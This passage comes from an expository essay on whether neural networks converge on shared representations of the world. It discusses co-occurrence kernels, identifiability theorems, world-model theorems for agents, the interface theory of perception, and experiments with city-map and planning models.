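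The two kernels do not contradict each other, though. The text's ratio of 1.25 is the average of the four ratios it merges (1.5, 1.5, 1 and 1), so the language model's kernel is a blurred version of the vision model's. The entries for blue are preserved only because red and orange are equally likely to occur with it.

Real observations rarely correspond one-to-one. Many photographs fit one caption, and one scene looks different from every angle. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly holds only when each kind of data carries all the information in the underlying events. They ask whether language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and how a picture could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that shared information limits similarity, but they propose this for a future theory and do not prove it. The proof also concerns contrastive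 learners, while the language models in their experiments learned by predicting text. For those models, they rely on other research suggesting that predictive learners also pick up co-occurrence.

### Colours in photographs and text

Huh and colleagues looked for the predicted agreement in real colours. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and calculated the PMI of every pair of colours. For the text, they put 20 colour words into short sentences and measured the distances between the vectors that two language models gave them, one contrastive and the other trained to fill in missing words. They then arranged the colours from each source in three dimensions to fit the distances as closely as possible, and rotated the results to line up with CIELAB, a colour space in which equal distances are meant to look equally large to people. All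 the layouts were roughly the same. The test on text repeated an earlier one by Mostafa Abdou and colleagues, who had also found that larger language models came closer to human colour perception.

Pixels and sentences give a similar layout, but the study only partly supports the theory. The visual layout comes directly from counting pixels, so it doesn't show what a trained vision model would learn. The researchers also did not check whether the language models' kernels equal the PMI of words in text.

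The match with CIELAB also favours a more human-centred reading than the name "Platonic" suggests. The wavelengths of visible light run in a straight line from red to violet, but violet looks slightly reddish to people, so we perceive colours as a circle. The circle depends on our eyes and brains as much as on light. A network that reproduces this layout has learned something real about how light affects creatures like us, but the layout for bees would be different.

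### What a co-occurrence table says about the world

The kernel that the derivation arrives at also depends on the time window used to count co-occurrences. If thunder follows lightning by ten seconds, the two hardly ever occur together within a one-second window and their PMI is negative, but within a one-minute window they nearly always do and it is high. Both kernels are accurate, so there is no single Platonic kernel until someone picks a window. A realist can answer that the set of kernels for all possible windows is a fact about the weather that nobody chose. Even so, two networks will match only if their training used comparable windows, and it is hard to say how many words of text correspond to a second of video.

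Counting co-occurrences also discards the order of events. If everything in the world happened in reverse, every pair of events would still fall inside the window exactly as often. The kernel would therefore be the same whether eggs broke or broken eggs reassembled themselves. Huh and colleagues write that the kernel captures "certain pairwise statistics" of the distribution over events. These statistics are not enough to predict what happens next, so even perfect convergence on this kernel would give networks only part of a world model.

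The mathematics also does not settle what an event is, since Huh and colleagues allow it to be merely an index of observations. *Reality and Practice*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, bases its objection on this point. It accepts the evidence of convergence and the use of kernels, but argues that the formalism does not need the Platonic picture. Its alternative comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy.

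The young Wittgenstein thought that language pictures reality. He later saw it as a collection of practices embedded in people's lives, as *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (2026) explains. He also doubted that everything we call by one name must have something in common. One member of a family may have traits *a* and *b*, another *b* and *c*, and a third *c* and *d*. The first and third share no trait, but overlapping resemblances connect them.

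*Reality and Practice* treats the categories in networks as useful compressions held together in this way. On this reading, vision and language models resemble each other because the same human activities produce both pictures and words. Networks converge on how people use things and words, so the structure they share reflects human practices at one point in time, and those practices keep changing. This view fits the pragmatist tradition well.

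However, the formalism includes neither human practice nor Plato's ideal reality; both are added by interpretation. The derivation would also apply to a barometer and a rain gauge on an uninhabited island, if each instrument's readings corresponded one-to-one with states of the weather. Two contrastive learners trained on those readings would share a kernel that no human practice had shaped. The Wittgensteinian reading is therefore a claim about today's training data, and evidence about that data can support or undermine it.

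Realists can also use the paper's concession that human practice couples vision and language "under physical constraint". People choose what to call fire and how often to photograph it, but they don't choose whether it is hot. Training networks on texts from different decades could test how much of the kernel depends on human practice and how much on physical constraint. If the relation between "fire" and "hot" stayed the same while the relation between "telephone" and "cable" changed, the stable part would be the better candidate for something independent of our habits. *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) offers a reason to expect capable networks to find the stable part. A system that has to predict well in changing conditions does best by relying on regularities that survive the changes. But that paper adds that these regularities tend to be causes only if the changes include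 many interventions and the world's mechanisms are largely separate from one another.

Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, take a position between the two. They find the evidence for a shared structure strong. Among other results, they cite an experiment in which Schnaus and colleagues matched pictures to category names without any paired examples, using only the relations within each set. The method assigned 51.1% of photographs to the correct class out of ten, compared with 10% for guessing. Ramidi and Scharp still reject the inference to a fundamental level of reality. The structure might come from the methods that produce the vectors, from how human brains process information, or from environments on Earth. The last possibility is compatible with the realist's claim of independence. If networks place "sky" near "blue" because of the Earth's atmosphere,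 they have learned something true that does not depend on any observer, although it might be false on another planet.

### When training leaves only one representation

The co-occurrence proof is part of a wider body of theory on identifiability. A representation is identifiable if the data and the training objective determine it completely, apart from a simple transformation such as a rotation.

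One identifiability theorem covers the next-word predictors that the co-occurrence proof leaves out. A language model typically turns a text *x* into a vector $f(x)$, has another vector $g(y)$ for each possible next token, and calculates the token's probability as

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\langle f(x),\,g(y)\rangle}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\langle f(x),\,g(y')\rangle}}$$

Suppose two models with vectors of the same length give identical probabilities for every text and every token. Suppose also that one model's vectors vary in every direction of its space, known as the diversity condition. Then a reversible linear map turns one model's text vectors into the other's, even if their architectures differ.

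A linear map can still change which items are neighbours. If three points lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the second is nearest to the first. Stretching the horizontal direction by a factor of three moves the second point to (3, 0), so the third becomes nearest. Two models could therefore meet the theorem's conditions perfectly and still have a low mutual nearest-neighbour score.

The theorem also requires identical predictions, which separately trained models never make. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that nearly identical predictions do not guarantee similar representations if closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which corresponds to the usual training objective. Suppose two classifiers both give a picture of a dog a 99.99% probability of being a dog, but one gives most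 of the remainder to "cat" and the other to "aeroplane". The difference barely affects the training objective, but one network may place dogs beside cats and the other beside aeroplanes. The researchers also found that image classifiers that performed about equally well had substantially different representations. In synthetic experiments, however, wider networks learned more similar representations, as the capacity hypothesis would predict.

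Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, show that if two models have close enough logits, their representations must be close to linearly related. This is a stricter comparison because logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, register differences between very unlikely answers. One can also derive a guarantee from the KL divergence, but only if no probability falls below some minimum *τ*. The squared logit distance is then at most 4(ln *τ*)²/*τ* times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, *τ* is at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. Good performance on the usual objective is therefore weak evidence, by itself, about whether two networks share a representation, and something else, such as the biases of training, must explain much of any convergence.

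These theorems compare networks with each other. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes that kind of result from a stronger one. A representation is statistically identifiable if every successful training run gives the same result, up to a simple transformation and a small error. It is structurally identifiable if the result also matches the hidden factors that generated the data. In the world with one word for red and orange, every perfectly trained contrastive text model would reach the same kernel, but that kernel would miss the real difference between the two colors.

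Statistical identifiability requires relatively little. Nelson and colleagues prove that if training fixes a network's outputs, and the later layers do not distort distances much, then training also nearly fixes the vectors in the inner layers, apart from rotations, reflections and shifts. In two separately trained copies of the small language model Pythia-160M, the vectors still differed after the best linear map by an average of about 13% of the diameter of the space.

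To reach structural identifiability, they have to add assumptions about the world. The hidden factors must be statistically independent, with distributions that are not bell-shaped, and the process that turns them into data must roughly preserve distances. In their example, a white square slides across a black picture. Each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is, so distances between pictures reflect distances between positions. The network must also be able to reconstruct its input perfectly. Under these conditions, a standard method called independent component analysis can nearly recover the original factors from the network's vectors, though not their order or signs.

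Nelson and colleagues also applied the method to OpenPhenom, a large network trained on microscope images of cells. These images vary with the cells' biology, such as whether a gene has been disabled, and with the microscope, laboratory and batch they came from. Both kinds of variation are regular features of the data, so networks trained on the images could all converge on a representation that mixes the two. After the researchers rescaled and rotated the vectors to separate independent factors, a classifier got better at recognising genetically altered cells in batches it had not seen. For the gene *MTOR*, its score rose from 0.663 to 0.705, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

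The improvement suggests that the assumptions were useful in this case, but it doesn't show that they were true. Nelson and colleagues say that nobody can check a similar assumption in an earlier theorem in practice without access to the hidden factors.

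## Does acting well require an accurate model of the world?

The identifiability theorems concern networks that only predict or encode data. Acting tests a model further, because plans based on a bad model tend to fail. If acting well requires an accurate model, the most useful model is also the most accurate one, and the choice between realism and pragmatism matters much less. If it doesn't, agents could act well on models that differ from one another and from the world.

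In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued instead that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it. The theorem does not refute him. As Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, it shows only that some optimal regulator chooses its action as a fixed function of the system's state. That function could be trivial, as with a heater that is always on in a place that is always cold.

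### Agents that cope with a changed environment

Richens and Everitt prove a stronger result about agents that keep making good decisions when their environment changes. They describe the environment as a causal network, made up of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. The agent makes one decision, and its payoff depends on that decision and some of the variables. Someone then intervenes on the environment, for example by fixing a variable at some value. The agent knows what has changed but can't retrain. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment, and has to judge their risks without experimenting on them.

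The theorem's first main assumption is that the decision does not affect the variables that determine the payoff, which fits forecasting and classification but not steering a robot. The second is that no single decision rule is best in every environment. If an agent decides optimally after every intervention of this kind and every random mixture of them, then for almost all such tasks, its decisions are enough to reconstruct the whole causal network among the variables that affect its payoff. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as one in which a variable changes how much the payoff varies but never its average.

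The proof finds the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a forecaster bets on whether a lawn is wet, and wins 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Turning on the sprinkler by hand makes the lawn wet with a probability *p* that we want to discover. We tell the forecaster that we will turn on the sprinkler with probability *q*, and otherwise cover the lawn so that it stays dry. The chance of a wet lawn is *qp*, so a good forecaster bets on "dry" when *q* is small and switches to "wet" once *qp* passes one half. If the switch comes at *q* = 0.625, then *p* = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

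A similar lottery with the sprinkler turned off might give a probability of 0.1. The bets would then show that the sprinkler affects the lawn, and by how much. Observation alone could show that wet lawns and running sprinklers go together, but not which causes which.

Real agents make mistakes, which Richens and Everitt measure by regret, the shortfall in expected payoff compared with the best possible decisions. When regret is small, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow at most in proportion to it, though some weak causal links may be impossible to detect. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

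The theorem gives realism only limited support. It requires an agent to cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, and no one has shown that a person or a neural network can do this. It covers only the variables that affect the payoff, so the forecaster can be wrong about the colour of the sprinkler. It also assumes a list of variables chosen in advance. The agent must get the relations among those variables right, but the proof doesn't show that it would have done worse with a different set of variables for the same garden.

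### Agents that pursue long goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. The agent's actions now change the world. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see exactly which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action in a given state has a fixed probability *P* of leading to each possible next state. A model here is a set of estimates of these probabilities.

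A goal can have several steps, such as reaching one state, taking a certain action there and then reaching another state. It can also offer alternatives. A maintenance robot, for example, could either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. Two numbers describe the agent's competence. It can handle goals with up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is always at least (1 − *δ*) times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can calculate a model of the environment whose error is at most

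$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The table gives this limit for a transition that happens half the time.

| Steps in the longest goals (*n*) | Maximum error for an optimal agent (*δ* = 0) | Maximum error for an agent with a tenth of the best possible success rate (*δ* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 5,001 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

An agent that can pursue very long goals must therefore contain accurate information about its environment, even if it is rather unreliable. For nearly optimal agents, the error shrinks faster than in the table, roughly in proportion to 1/*n*.

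The proof again relies on a switch in behaviour. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70% of the time, and an agent has to press it ten times. The agent succeeds if it starts with action *a* and the door opens at most *r* times, or if it starts with action *b* and the door opens more than *r* times. Its first action shows which outcome it is aiming for. If *r* is six, the door opens more than six times with probability 0.65, so an optimal agent starts with *b*. If *r* is seven, the door opens at most seven times with probability 0.62, so the agent starts with *a*. An observer who sees this switch can infer that the true probability of the door opening on each press is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred presses, that range would be about a tenth as wide.

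Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the models extracted from them. These models were still good on average, and their errors fell at about the rate expected from the theorem as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Short-sighted agents are an exception. An agent whose goals all concern only the result of its next action needs to know only which action is most likely to work. If it always presses button A instead of button B, it might live in a world where A works 90% of the time and B 20%, or in one where A works 3% of the time and B 2%. Richens and colleagues prove that, even if such an agent is optimal, its behaviour can't be used to infer a limit on any single probability. Goals that take many steps are different because they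 require the agent to compare the chances of many sequences of events.

The guarantee is also weak for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, even an optimal agent with 51-step goals is only guaranteed to estimate that probability to within about 0.006, six times its actual value, so the agent could treat the event as impossible.

Richens and colleagues also conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose a lamp and a buzzer always go on together because the lamp triggers the buzzer. An agent that knows how likely each combination is after each action can plan perfectly without knowing which device triggers the other. It needs to know that only if someone might disconnect one of them.

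Neither theorem directly supports the claim that capable networks share representations. Both show that an agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but neither shows that the agent stores or uses that information in any particular form. A large enough table of goals and responses could satisfy the 2025 theorem, though Li and colleagues would not call it a model. The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent observes the full state of the world, whereas a vision or language model receives only what a camera or a writer recorded. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent must learn about the parts it cannot observe.

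### Models that only get the values right

Engineers often want less than a full model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) recommends capturing only the properties relevant to a model's purpose. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a definition.

Reinforcement learning is a way of training agents by reward. Many planning methods in this field estimate the value of each state, meaning the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. The planner starts with rough estimates *v* and repeatedly improves them. For a policy *π*, which is a rule for choosing actions, one update is

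$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r+\gamma\,v(s')\,\right]$$

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next state, and *γ* is a number below 1 that discounts the future. The planner uses its model to calculate the average. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of value functions, if they produce the same updates for all of them. A planner that uses only those policies and functions will compute the same updates with either model, even if one is badly wrong about the world.

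For example, a robot in a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares, might move along a corridor of three squares. It can move left, move right or wait, and it earns 1 point when it reaches the food on square 3, which ends the task. The walls are either red or blue, and they change colour at every step. With *γ* = 0.9, square 2 is worth 1 and square 1 is worth 0.9, whatever the colour. A correct model of the corridor, a model that wrongly treats the wall colour as fixed, and a model that leaves out colour therefore all lead to the same plan. For this task, the false model is as useful as the correct one, and the model without colour takes the least computation.

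Now add a second task, in which food counts only if the walls are blue when the robot arrives.

| Robot's position and wall colour | Value in the first task, any of the models | Value in the second task, true model | Value in the second task, model with fixed colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square 1, red | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 |
| Square 1, blue | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Square 2, red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square 2, blue | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

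The false model now causes mistakes. On square 2 with blue walls, a robot that uses it goes straight for the food, arrives as the walls turn red and gets nothing. A robot that uses the true model waits one step first. The model without colour cannot represent the task. But if the corridor also had a humming noise that affected neither task, a model could still be wrong about the noise without causing mistakes in either.

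Grimm and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Adding policies or value functions can shrink the set of equivalent models but never enlarge it, and the true model is always in the set. Only the true model remains if the policies cover every action in every state and every possible function of the state can be written as a weighted sum of the value functions. Adding a value function that is a weighted sum of the existing ones rules out no more models, so a third task that rewarded the robot twice as much for the same food would teach it nothing more about the corridor.

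When a model has limited capacity, training it for general accuracy can even lead to worse decisions. Grimm and colleagues compared small models trained to predict the next state as well as possible with small models trained for value equivalence. They used a gridworld with four rooms, a game of catching a falling object, and the task of balancing a pole on a cart. The models trained for value equivalence generally led to better decisions, especially when capacity was low. A small model trained to predict everything uses capacity on details that don't affect the reward. Grimm and colleagues suggest that several successful systems rely on the same principle, including MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind.

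These results are compatible with the theorem about long goals. Richens and colleagues allow any state of the environment to be a goal, so their agent might have to reach square 2 while the walls are red. An agent that can do this reliably must represent colour. Grimm and colleagues let the designer choose which policies and value functions matter, so the model can omit colour if none of the chosen ones depend on it.

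### Fitness beats truth

Natural selection might favour the same economy in animals. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his collaborators argue that our senses evolved to guide useful behaviour, not to show us the world as it is. They compare perception to a computer desktop, where files appear as icons that look like nothing inside the machine. On their view, which they call the interface theory of perception, even space, time and physical objects are such icons.

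*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020) proves that a strategy that only maximises expected fitness does better than one that estimates the true state of the world. Suppose an animal has to choose between two patches. From what it can see, the first has a 40% chance of being empty, a 30% chance of containing berries worth 10, and a 30% chance of containing nuts worth 10. The second is certain to yield 4. An animal that acts on the most probable state will treat the first patch as empty and take the 4. An animal that compares average payoffs will choose the first patch and get 6 on average.

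However, the second animal's success depends on correct probabilities, whether it calculates with them or natural selection has built them into its habits. The example is an argument against acting on a single best guess, but it doesn't show that an animal would do better with false beliefs about how likely the berries are.

Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, base their argument on how payoffs vary with the amount of a resource. They imagine a creature that sees only two shades of grey and eats a resource that comes in different amounts. If more is always better, the creature does well to see light grey for large amounts and dark grey for small ones. But often a moderate amount is best, as with oxygen, which must stay within a narrow range for us to survive. The fittest creature then sees light grey for moderate amounts and dark grey for both extremes,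 so its perceptions scramble the order from less to more. Prakash and colleagues call a perception veridical, or truthful, only if it preserves such structure.

They then count how many payoff functions preserve order, meaning that the payoff either never falls or never rises as the amount increases. With ten possible amounts and ten possible payoffs, about one in 67,000 of the functions that reach the highest payoff somewhere does so. The share goes to zero as these numbers grow. They prove similar results for three other structures, including the symmetries involved in rotating and rearranging objects.

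The count gives every possible function the same weight, and nearly all of them jump about at random. Under such a function, three grams of a substance might be deadly, four nourishing and five deadly again. Prakash and colleagues defend equal weights as the only unbiased choice, and challenge critics to explain why natural selection would favour any other weighting. One answer is that similar amounts of a substance usually have similar effects on a body, and there would be little point in perceiving amounts if they didn't.

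The creature with the scrambled order also may not perceive anything falsely. Light grey reliably indicates that the amount is moderate, which is a fact about the world. The creature cannot tell large amounts from small ones, but lacking that information does not make its perception false. The claim that space and objects are mere icons needs more support than this example provides.

Critics also object that the argument undermines its own evidence. Biologists learned about natural selection by looking at fossils, animals and DNA. If perception misrepresents all of these, we seem to lose our reason to believe the theory that led to this conclusion. Prakash and colleagues reply that they need only the theory's abstract core, in which things vary, some variants do better, and those are retained. This core, often called Universal Darwinism, does not mention organisms or DNA. Bagwell (2023),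 in *Debunking interface theory*, argues that the reply leads to a fatal dilemma.

The reply does seem too weak. The abstract core is mathematics that holds wherever its conditions are met, but Hoffman's conclusion requires that a process meeting those conditions actually shaped human perception, and the evidence for that comes from organisms. Hoffman's side could still argue conditionally that if standard biology is true, our perceptions are not veridical. This would be a problem for realists who rely on evolution to explain why the senses are trustworthy, but it would give nobody a reason to believe the interface theory itself.

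### Many goals and one way of seeing

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) accept that selection acts only on fitness, but question the assumption that an animal has one goal. Suppose a frog's eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. A frog that sees moderate salinity as one colour and both extremes as another will lay its eggs in the right place. But if the frog also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it has to tell fresh water from very salty water.

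Berke and colleagues tested the idea with simulated evolution, using a set-up close to that of Hoffman's group. A resource came in 11 amounts, and each agent saw every amount as either red or green. In each generation, 1,000 agents made 100 choices, and those with higher total payoffs had more offspring, with occasional mutations. A way of seeing counted as veridical if one colour covered all the smaller amounts and the other covered all the larger ones. They excluded payoffs that only rose or only fell with the amount, since these trivially favour veridical perception. They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of tasks.

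| Number of different payoff functions | Simulations in which a veridical way of seeing became the most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Simulations with a single task largely reproduced the earlier result in favour of interfaces. Many of the random tasks were nearly alike, so the high numbers further down don't show that accuracy needs hundreds of goals. In further simulations with only two tasks, veridical perception won 10% of the time when the payoffs overlapped almost completely, 91% when they overlapped by about half, and always when they overlapped by about a tenth.

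The agents had to see the resource the same way whatever their current goal, though they could act on what they saw differently. Berke and colleagues base this condition on a disputed theory that our goals don't change what we see. For example, the lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after we measure them and find them equal. Without the condition, an agent could use a different interface for each goal, and none of the interfaces would have to be accurate. The condition may fit some neural networks poorly, because a language model can process the same sentence differently depending on the instruction before it.

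Whether acting well requires accuracy also depends on an agent's capacity. Berke and colleagues expect their result to hold in richer environments as long as the tasks far outnumber the dimensions along which an agent can perceive. An agent with more dimensions than tasks could devote a separate dimension to each task, and each could be a specialised interface, so extra capacity would then weaken the pressure towards accuracy. Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to be more likely to converge, but a very large network with few distinct tasks might have room for many useful shortcuts instead.

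The simulated agents also learn very little about the world. With two colours, even the best veridical strategy only separates roughly the lower half of the amounts from the upper half. It wins because neighbouring amounts tend to have similar payoffs, so giving neighbours the same colour is useful for many tasks. The simulations therefore show that varied goals can favour preserving an order that exists in the environment, but not that evolution would lead to a detailed picture of the environment.

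### Which mistakes are costly

In all these cases, accuracy helps because mistakes can reduce the agent's success. A model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect that success, and a broader range of goals or circumstances leaves fewer such things. Huh and colleagues describe this pressure as coming from many tasks, but the number of tasks is a poor measure of it. In the simulations, two very different tasks improved accuracy more than many similar ones did. Value equivalence gives a precise reason, since a new task narrows the choice of models only if its values are not a combination of values the model already gets right.

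Anything that changes which word comes next affects the success of a network that learns by predicting text. The network's goals therefore cover a very broad range of what people write down, but exclude anything that leaves no trace in text. In a world with one word for red and orange, the network could confuse the two colours without predicting text any worse, but a robot picking ripe fruit would need to tell them apart.

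This gives realism some support, because a broadly capable agent has to get many relations in its environment right, and those relations hold whether or not the agent cares about them. Pragmatists can reply that which relations it has to get right still depends on its purposes. Both points apply to the corridor. The robot with two tasks needs the true pattern of colours, which exists independently of anyone's purposes, but it needs that pattern only because someone made the food depend on it.

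By the same reasoning, greater ability does not always make agents' models converge. If two agents take on more goals that depend on the same features of the world, their models have to agree about those features. But if one agent's new goals depend on colour and the other's on sound, both models can become more accurate without becoming more alike.

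## One world, different tasks and different bodies

Realists and pragmatists differ most in what they predict for systems that share a world but have different tasks or senses. Ordinary vision and language models are hard to test this on, because researchers can't list everything their training data depended on or change one task at a time. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, avoided both problems by using an artificial world that consists only of the positions of cities.

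### Seven tasks on one map

The world is a flat map of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Each city's name is a random number, which gives no hint of its location. Park generated a million examples for each of seven geometric tasks and trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict them one character at a time. A typical example gives the distance between cities 865 and 4879 as 769. Park never gave the networks coordinates, so they could learn about the map only from such examples.

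Some tasks reveal more about the map than others. Stretching the whole map from east to west would change most distances, but lines that crossed before would still cross.

| Task | What the network has to work out | Changes to the map that leave every answer the same |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two cities are | Shifting, rotating or mirroring |
| Perimeter | The length of an outline through several cities | Shifting, rotating or mirroring |
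| Angle | The angle that three cities form | Shifting, rotating, mirroring or resizing |
| Triangle area | The area between three cities | Shifting, rotating, mirroring, or stretching one way while squeezing the other way to match |
| Compass | Which of eight directions leads from one city to another | Shifting or resizing |
| Inside | Whether a city lies within the boundary around several others | Shifting, rotating, mirroring, resizing or stretching |
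| Crossing | Whether the lines joining two pairs of cities cross | Shifting, rotating, mirroring, resizing or stretching |

Networks trained on a single task learned six of the seven tasks accurately and failed only at crossing. In those six cases, a linear function could recover the cities' coordinates from the network's vectors, so by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's test, each network contained a model of the map. But the networks arranged the cities very differently. Training on distances produced long threads of cities, training on angles produced a sheet, and training on compass directions produced separate clumps. The CKA between networks trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48. Networks trained on the same task from different random starting values sometimes differed a lot too.

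Surprisingly, the networks trained on distances were the least like the others. Distances determine the whole map apart from shifts, rotations and mirror images, all of which CKA ignores. Angles leave the map's size undetermined too, but CKA also ignores size. The two tasks therefore require the same map, yet they led to different arrangements, so the information a task requires does not determine how a network arranges its vectors.

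Park then gave each network two tasks. The CKA between these networks was always above 0.84. Networks with no task in common averaged about 0.85 in the last three of their six layers, making them nearly as similar as networks with the same two tasks but different starting values, which scored at least 0.89. The width of the vectors can't explain these scores, since random vectors of the same width would score only about 0.05. Adding a third task raised CKA only a little further in the last three layers.

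Better performance can't explain the growth either, because the single-task networks were already accurate. All the networks processed 42 million examples, but those with two tasks saw twice as many different ones, and this greater variety may have contributed. No network could learn crossing as its only task, but networks could learn it alongside any other. When a network learned all seven tasks, its vectors formed a recognisable map of the world along the two directions in which they varied most.

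This experiment gives realists considerable support. Networks that shared no task came to resemble each other, and the positions of the cities must explain why, since they were the only thing the tasks had in common. The fact that people photograph and write about the same things can't explain this resemblance. The experiment is also the clearest evidence for the pressure that Huh and colleagues call multitask scaling.

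Pragmatists can reply that the networks were under almost the same constraints. All seven tasks concerned the same two coordinates, and every network had the same architecture. If one group had answered questions about location and another about population, neither would have needed the other's information. The single-task results also fit pragmatism well, since equally accurate networks represented the same world differently when their tasks differed. Huh and colleagues can accept those results because they limit their hypothesis to systems that do many things. Park calls the support for that hypothesis partial, since the networks were small and of one type.

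### Adding Atlantis

A person who learns how far a new town is from several old ones can also say which of them are north of it. Park tested whether the seven-task network could do something similar by adding 100 invented cities, called Atlantis, in the middle of the Atlantic. The network received 100,000 new examples from a single task, each involving at least one Atlantis city, along with some of its old training data. When it learned about Atlantis from angles, it improved on all the other tasks, but when it learned from distances, it could answer only questions about distance.

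Learning from distances even made results worse when combined with other tasks. Park expected a network that learned about Atlantis from two tasks to do about as well as with the better task alone, but most pairs that included distance did worse. A linear function fitted to the old cities then misplaced the Atlantis cities by nearly ten times as much as when the network had learned about them from other tasks. A network that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed it correctly, so the location did not cause the errors. A network with about four times as many parameters had the same problem.

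The tasks that spread new knowledge badly tended to be those whose single-task networks had been unlike the others. This is a correlation, and Park does not claim that making the networks more alike would solve the problem. Still, the seven-task network had what looks like one map for all its tasks, and it did not update that map when it learned something new about distances. A realist can blame the training method, because the map could have included Atlantis. But a similarity score from before the update would not have revealed the weakness.

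### Planning with different encoders

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, kept the task the same and changed how the networks see. In each world model, a fixed, pretrained encoder turns camera images into vectors. A predictor, which is a six-layer transformer in every model, learns to predict the next image's vectors from those of recent images and the actions taken. A planner then uses the predictor to compare possible action sequences and picks the one it predicts will end closest to the goal.

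The researchers used three kinds of transformer encoder. DINOv2, which they used in four sizes, learned from pictures without captions; SigLIP learned from pictures with captions; and MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures. They also used ResNet, an older convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. They trained a predictor on each encoder in five simulated environments, two for navigation, one for pushing an object, and two for handling rope or loose grains. As the reference for comparison, they used the fully trained predictor built on the smallest DINOv2, because it planned well. They measured similarity with the mutual nearest-neighbour score.

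The predictors built on SigLIP and MAE became more like the yardstick in most environments as training went on. Those built on the larger DINOv2 encoders were similar to it from early on, while the ResNet predictor's similarity to it stayed low. The encoders were already somewhat alike, but after one round of training the predictors were usually less alike than their encoders. By the tenth round, the predictors had often become more alike again without moving back towards their encoders. Learning to predict the results of actions therefore seems to have produced some of the agreement.

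The ResNet predictor may have failed to converge because it performed its task poorly, in which case realists would not expect it to converge. The planning results support this explanation in four of the five environments.

| Encoder | PointMaze, success | PushT, success | Wall, success | Rope, error | Granular, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 76% | 26% | 30% | 1.73 | 0.85 |
| MAE | 88% | 72% | 56% | 1.27 | 0.30 |
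| SigLIP | 100% | 68% | 86% | 1.33 | 0.42 |
| DINOv2, smallest | 100% | 90% | 90% | 1.24 | 0.50 |
| DINOv2, three larger sizes | 72–74% | 88–90% | 78–92% | 1.11–1.19 | 0.48–0.60 |

PointMaze, where the system steers through a maze, is the exception. There the ResNet model planned about as well as the three larger DINOv2 models, yet Li and colleagues report that it was less similar to the yardstick, so weak planning can't fully explain its lower similarity. But their evidence on PointMaze is mixed. In two-dimensional plots of the vectors, the ResNet predictor moves closer to the transformer pattern in PointMaze but not in Wall or PushT. For models trained longer, they list ResNet as the least similar only in Wall, Rope and Granular. The larger DINOv2 models are also closely related to the yardstick, so their similarity to it is weak evidence about planning.

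The comparison also doesn't isolate architecture. The encoders differ in how they were trained, and Li and colleagues left ResNet out of their stitching tests because its output does not fit the grid of image patches that the other predictors use. If that output loses information about where things are, a realist can say that the ResNet predictor had less information than the others. A fairer test would use a convolutional encoder with the same training and the same kind of output as a transformer.

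In those stitching tests, Li and colleagues joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained small networks to translate between them. DINOv2 followed by SigLIP reached the goal 90% of the time in PointMaze and 62% in Wall. But MAE followed by DINOv2 succeeded 74% of the time in PointMaze and only 2% in Wall, and MAE followed by SigLIP never succeeded in Wall. They attribute this to MAE's weaker planning in Wall. That explanation seems insufficient, because the complete MAE model succeeded there 56% of the time, and DINOv2 followed by MAE succeeded 42% of the time. MAE's early layers seem to have held information that its own later layers could use and those of the other models could not. So even predictors that shared a task and had grown more alike were not always interchangeable.

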